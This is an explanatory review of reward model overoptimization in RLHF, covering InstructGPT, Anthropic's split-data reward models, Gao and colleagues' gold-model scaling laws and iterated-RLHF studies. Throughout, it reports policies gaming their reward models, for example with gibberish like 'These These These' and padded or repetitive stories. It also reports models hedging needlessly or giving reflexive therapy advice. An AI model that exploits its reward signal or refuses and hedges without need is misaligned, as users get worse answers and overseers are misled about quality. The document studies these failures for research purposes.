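In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, most of them written by OpenAI's customers. Labelers preferred the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

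Training with PPO also made the model worse at several standard language tests, an effect the paper calls an "alignment tax". The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested without examples in the prompt. The last column is for the final InstructGPT, whose PPO training also included text from GPT-3's original training data.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with original data |
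|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

These losses are poor evidence of exploitation. On DROP and HellaSwag, most of the loss already appears in the supervised model, which had not trained against a reward model. (PPO started from a slightly different supervised model, so this comparison only approximately separates the loss due to PPO.) The larger PPO losses on SQuAD and translation don't show exploitation either, because the reward model scored responses to customers' prompts, and a policy can improve at those while getting worse at translation. A wordier answer can also lose points on SQuAD and DROP, which measure overlap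 with a short correct answer.

The researchers tried to reverse a smaller model's losses on SQuAD and DROP by strengthening the KL penalty. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the model did not fully recover. The penalty compares the trained model with the one it started from only on responses to the training prompts, which may be why it doesn't protect skills that those prompts seldom require. Mixing in pretraining data worked better and hardly changed labelers' preferences.

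In another experiment, more relevant to exploitation, Ouyang and colleagues varied β with the original data mixed in and had people rate the responses. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. With β = 2, if one response scores a point higher than another, even the ideal policy increases its relative likelihood only about 1.6 times compared with the starting model, so the policy learns very little. The poor ratings at 0 are consistent with overoptimization, but the paper doesn't show the responses, and removing the penalty could also have made training less stable.

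InstructGPT sometimes hedged when the answer was obvious. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers rewarded hedging because their instructions encouraged humility, and that the reward model learned this preference. They could easily have tested this by having the reward model score a plain answer and a hedged one, as Stiennon and colleagues had done with altered summaries, but they report no such test.

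### Safeguards in use by 2022

By 2022, a KL penalty was standard in language projects that used reinforcement learning. Most teams also collected labels on newer models' output and checked quality by some means other than the reward model's score.

| Project | Limit on the policy | Labels on newer models | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabi and colleagues | No KL penalty | Two or three rounds of new sketches | Trials on the real robot |
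| Wu and colleagues | KL penalty, β usually 0.02 | Many rounds | Ratings by people who had read the book |
| *WebGPT* | KL penalty, β = 0.02, and early stopping | Comparisons from many different models | New judges with minimal instructions |
| Menick and colleagues | KL penalty of varying strength | Six rounds | Ratings of support and plausibility |
| Ouyang and colleagues | KL penalty, β = 0.02, and original training data | Some comparisons from PPO policies | Labelers who had supplied no training data |

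OpenAI's three projects all used a β of about 0.02, less than half the 0.05 used for the final summarization policies in 2020. OpenAI published little evidence for the choice. Wu and colleagues chose theirs "in an ad-hoc way" to keep the KL divergence in a range that seemed reasonable. In *WebGPT*, the researchers used human evaluations to compare a couple of KL limits at the largest model size, and the results guided their choice for the smaller models. They stopped the three policies at about 7 to 12 nats. Only the InstructGPT paper shows human ratings across a range of β.

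Labelers who had not produced InstructGPT's training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. In a related test, reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by other labelers. These findings addressed one objection to the earlier summarization results by showing that the policy had not merely learned the tastes of a few people. Neither test can detect a mistake that most labelers make, such as rewarding unnecessary caution.

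Teams also blocked some shortcuts in advance. Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge a summary in light of its length, so that the policy couldn't gain by always writing as much as possible. The browser in *WebGPT* hid results from Reddit and Quora, where the model might have found an answer to copy. GopherCite's software could force its quotations to match the source word for word, which prevented invented evidence.

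*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue system that writes search queries. A program sends each query to Google and inserts the results before Sparrow replies, so Sparrow can't make up the results, though it can influence them through the query.

A model that cites real sources can still mislead. *WebGPT* warns that its training encourages a model to pick references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. Because a web page can support a false answer, GopherCite did not become more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its reward model received only the quoted passage, to match what the raters saw, so a quotation taken out of context could score well with both.

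## Experiments with a model in place of the human judge

The evaluations of GopherCite and other large systems were too small to detect mild overoptimization because people had to judge every answer. Some researchers avoided this limit by replacing the human judge with a model that could score any output, and they treated its score as the true reward. They used the scores to label comparisons, trained a new reward model on those labels, and trained a policy against that reward model. With some computation, they could also score everything the policy wrote and so track the true reward throughout training.

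The Atari teams had used the game score in the same way. Unlike a game score, which is correct by definition, a model that stands in for a reader can itself be exploited.

### A review classifier as the judge

Ziegler and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2019, before they turned to human labelers. They trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones, and defined the true reward as the logarithm of the odds that a text is positive, so a score of 0 means even odds and a score of 3 means about 20 to 1. The policy, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, took 32 to 64 tokens from a book as input and generated the next 24. In place of a human labeler, a program always picked the highest-scoring of four continuations.

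This let the researchers compare a policy trained on a learned reward model with one trained directly on the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is a person's opinion. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices from the artificial labeler, training on the learned reward model worked nearly as well as training on the classifier itself. Policies sometimes improved faster with the learned model early in training. But the researchers kept these policies about 8 nats from the starting model, so the experiment gives little evidence about stronger optimization.

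Policies that moved further from the original model earned more reward but wrote less natural text. Without a KL penalty, the policy reached the score of about +8.0 mentioned earlier, or odds of nearly 3,000 to 1, by writing "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" after every opening passage. A policy trained with a bonus for varied output instead of the penalty scored about the same. It produced several kinds of gibberish, many containing "Love this ride".

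The +8.0 is the classifier's score, which the experiment used as the true reward. The gibberish was therefore almost perfect by that measure, and it takes a human reader to see that something went wrong.

The classifier was also a poor substitute for human judges on ordinary text. A policy trained to maximize its score, this time with a KL penalty, tended to write text that resembled positive customer reviews. It continued one story with "I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." In 77 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred the continuations of a policy trained on 5,000 human choices to those of the classifier-trained policy.

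### A second reward model trained on separate data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know how far they could trust the reward models used to train a chat assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they write that the rigorous test is to have people compare snapshots of the policy, but that this is slow and expensive. As a cheaper check, they split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against the first model and used the second to score its output.

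The second model was trained on human comparisons and did not supply the labels for the first, so its score is only another estimate of quality. The score helps detect exploitation because some of a reward model's errors come from the particular comparisons it was trained on. A policy can exploit those errors in the first model, but the second is unlikely to share all of them.

The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's score was higher, and the gap grew. Across seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were more robust to exploitation than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

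Bai and colleagues warn that these experiments are not conclusive, because both models may fail in the same way. A problem from earlier in the project shows how. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they advised users to seek therapy when they expressed the slightest displeasure. The labelers for harmlessness had picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data contained little information about what a very good reply looks like. A random split would leave this gap in both halves of the data, and the second model would probably have given the same replies high scores.

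The experiments also revealed a regularity that later work built on. For much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size s to the policy. The divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it has no term proportional to s and grows like s². The starting model was not optimized for the reward, so the reward can grow in proportion to s. Putting the two together,

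KL ≈ a s² and reward ≈ b s, so reward ≈ (b/√a) √KL

where a and b are constants. They used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001, which subtracts 0.1 points at a divergence of 100 nats, and suspected that it might be unnecessary.

### The gold reward model

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI combined the artificial labeler with much larger models in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, published on October 19, 2022. Their judge, the gold reward model, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to customers' instructions, marking the response it scored higher in each pair as better. Gao and colleagues set aside 10 percent of the pairs for testing and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against these reward models with PPO and best-of-n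 sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. They set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all the PPO runs, so that a policy kept moving away from the starting model and a single run produced a whole curve.

As Stiennon's team had found with human judges, the gold score rose and then fell while the trained reward model's score kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later reports the same pattern in training without a separate reward model, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes.

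### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues went beyond the earlier work by fitting formulas to the curves. Because of the square-root relation, they measured distance as d = √KL. The gold score R then follows

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

They found these formulas by trying several rather than deriving them from a theory. α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, α is the rate at which the gold score first rises with d. The β term bends the curve downwards.

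Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values of d into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α / (2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / (4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
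| d at which the gain has vanished | α / β | exp(α/β) |

A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

Suppose best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. At the peak, the score is 1.25 standard deviations above the starting policy's. By 25 nats, four times the peak's divergence, it would fall back to where it started. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would be twice as high and would come at four times the divergence.

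The reinforcement learning curve is far more sensitive to β. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 37 nats with a gold score of 1.5. Lowering β to 0.20 moves the peak to 148 nats and raises its gold score to 2.4. A small error in the fitted β can therefore put the predicted peak far from the actual one.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the complete curves when they chose it. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

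### Two kinds of error

Gao and colleagues connect α and β to two ways in which Goodhart's law can operate. In the first, called regressional, the reward model's score is the true value plus independent noise, and selecting for a high score partly selects for noise. If the true value and the noise both follow bell curves with mean zero, then

expected true value = score × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

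With equal variances, an output that scores 2 has a gold score of 1 on average. Half of every increase in the score is real, so this kind of noise can slow the rise of the gold score but can never make it fall.

The researchers attribute the fall mostly to the second kind of error, extremal error, which occurs when the policy produces outputs unlike the training data and the relation between score and quality no longer holds. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long. On this reading, noise lowers α, while β measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar outputs. The two effects may not separate so neatly in practice, since the formulas were chosen because they fit the data.

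### Size of the reward model, the data and the policy

With a formula for each curve, the researchers could describe how a whole curve changes with size by following two numbers.

| What varied | Range | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model size | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | 1.2-billion-parameter policy, 90,000 comparisons | Gold scores improved, and the coefficients changed smoothly |
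| Number of comparisons | Up to 90,000 | 12-million-parameter reward model | Gold scores improved, but the coefficients followed no clean trend |
| Policy size | 1.2 and 6 billion parameters | 12-million-parameter reward model | The larger policy gained less, and both peaked at about the same KL divergence |

For reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell as the models grew. Researchers could therefore use measurements on a few small reward models to predict the peak for a larger one.

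Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed barely better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for the missing rule about data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They begin with a bound. If the true rewards of the starting model's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then a policy K nats away can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, which gives

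gain ≤ σ √(2K)

A KL budget K of 2 nats allows a gain of at most two standard deviations of true reward, however good the reward model is. A similar argument limits how much can be learned from M comparisons. Under both limits, the achievable gain grows like the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

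The study tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0 percent, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. Tests with two larger reward models favoured the square root. Either way, the returns diminish quickly, since √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold. The study reweighted or selected samples from the starting model and trained no policies, so it does not show whether PPO follows the same rule.

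Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on test comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and data, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report a counterexample in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one, either at once or after writing out their reasoning. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter model that answered at once. One of the models that reasoned first agreed with the gold model on 79.2 percent of a fixed set of story pairs at one stage of training, and on 82.3 percent at a later stage. But the gold model gave lower ratings to a policy trained on the later version than to one trained on the earlier version.

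They also found that policy size can matter more than it did in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. With a reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating after about 320 training steps, and an 8-billion-parameter policy after about 130. The larger policy may have begun exploiting the judge's weaknesses sooner. However, Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence, not training steps. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the larger policy may have moved away from its starting point in fewer steps.

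### Doubts about the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty by training policies with different penalty coefficients, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made the policy settle at a certain distance from its starting point, but an unpenalized policy that had moved equally far had about the same gold score. In this setting, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

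The penalty raised the trained reward model's score at a given distance, as theory predicts, but the gold score did not rise. The extra score was therefore mostly error, as it was for the penalized policy in the earlier example with three summaries.

This finding is compatible with Stiennon's curve. The policies with weak penalties had also moved further, and distance alone could explain their worse summaries. But the finding casts doubt on the idea that a penalty steers a policy towards better text than early stopping would. A penalty may still be convenient, because a policy that settles at a safe distance doesn't have to be stopped at the right moment. Gao and colleagues add that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which slows its movement even without a penalty.

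Later results on the KL penalty are mixed. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO on an ordinary reward model gave much better policies with a KL penalty than without one. That comparison shows that some limit on optimization helps, but early stopping might have helped as much. The same paper trains a reward model to give cautious scores to unfamiliar responses, and with that model the policy did better without the penalty.

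*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that with KL penalties, the gold score kept rising only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. A method that instead limited the policy to responses covered by the reward model's training data avoided overoptimization at larger distances. This fits the view that distance from the starting policy is a rough measure of how unfamiliar the policy's text is to the reward model. A policy can move far and still write text that the reward model judges accurately, or move a little and write text that it misjudges.

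Even so, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that dropped the penalty. At least one of those runs used fixed rules to check answers, so it had no learned reward model to exploit.

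### Repeated relabeling

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what happens when researchers collect new labels and retrain the reward model k times. They assumed that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, so each round covers d/k. The gold score is then k times the gain from one round:

R = k × (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)] = d (α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the distance d into k rounds raises the gold score by βd log k compared with a single round. In the example with α = 0.7 and β = 0.25, splitting the distance to the old peak into four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.5 to 3.6. The formula can't hold for every k, because the predicted gain grows without limit as the rounds get smaller and more numerous. This happens because the formula has an infinite slope near the starting policy, where the researchers already knew the fit was wrong.

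Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi ran repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. The researchers repeated nearly every condition with eight random seeds.

Policies that continued from where the previous round stopped, so that their distances accumulated, matched the formula's assumptions most closely but performed worst. After overoptimizing in the second round, they did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their output had lost so much variety that further training achieved little. The formula may still describe rounds that end before the peak, but Wolf and colleagues did not test this.

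In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once a policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model each round kept a positive gold score even at large distances. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results.

Part of that advantage comes from having more data. But even when the reward model trained only on the latest comparisons, which were no more numerous than the first round's, policies held up much better than in the first round. The Atari experiments left open whether online agents benefited from new labels or from spending less time on each version of the reward model. In these runs, every policy trained on one frozen reward model for the same 6,000 steps, so the protection must have come from the new comparisons.

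### Errors that the gold model shares

All of these results depend on the gold model's scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reused the design, explains that researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the reward models trained on its labels, because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But a larger model can still score answers wrongly. If it scores padded answers too highly, the smaller model will learn to do the same from its labels. A policy that pads its answers will then score well on both models, and the experiment will record an improvement even though a careful reader would recognize exploitation.

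Gao and colleagues give an example in which the gold model itself makes a mistake, on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer that calls a pothole a "structural vulnerability", which the gold model scored at 0.55. Anyone who relied on the gold score would wrongly conclude that more optimization had helped, though one riddle proves little about averages over many prompts.

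Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the setting might not carry over to real projects because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. The main limitation they name is that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, and they give the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example.

Shared errors would usually make exploitation look milder than it is, so they don't explain the fall in the gold score well. A more serious problem is that the gold model may also become unreliable on strange text, as the review classifier did. The measured peak could then be too high or too low, and too early or too late. The human judgments of 2020 support the general shape of the curve but can't confirm the coefficients.

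Using different kinds of models as the gold model and the trained reward models should reduce the errors they share. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and trained reward models from the Qwen family, and the gold score still changed in an orderly way with more data. But models from different companies may still share some errors because they learn from much of the same internet text.

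Raychev and colleagues used a single model family throughout, and their result could depend on that choice. In seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered at once trained better policies than reasoning judges, although the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories. The gold model also answers at once, so it may score stories more like the judges that do the same. When the researchers had a larger model compare the two groups' best stories, it chose those from the direct-answer side in 42 of 80 cases, just over half.

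In one of these settings, 94 percent of the stories from the best policy on the direct-answer side opened with the same line. The gold model still rated that policy highly because it compared only two stories at a time.
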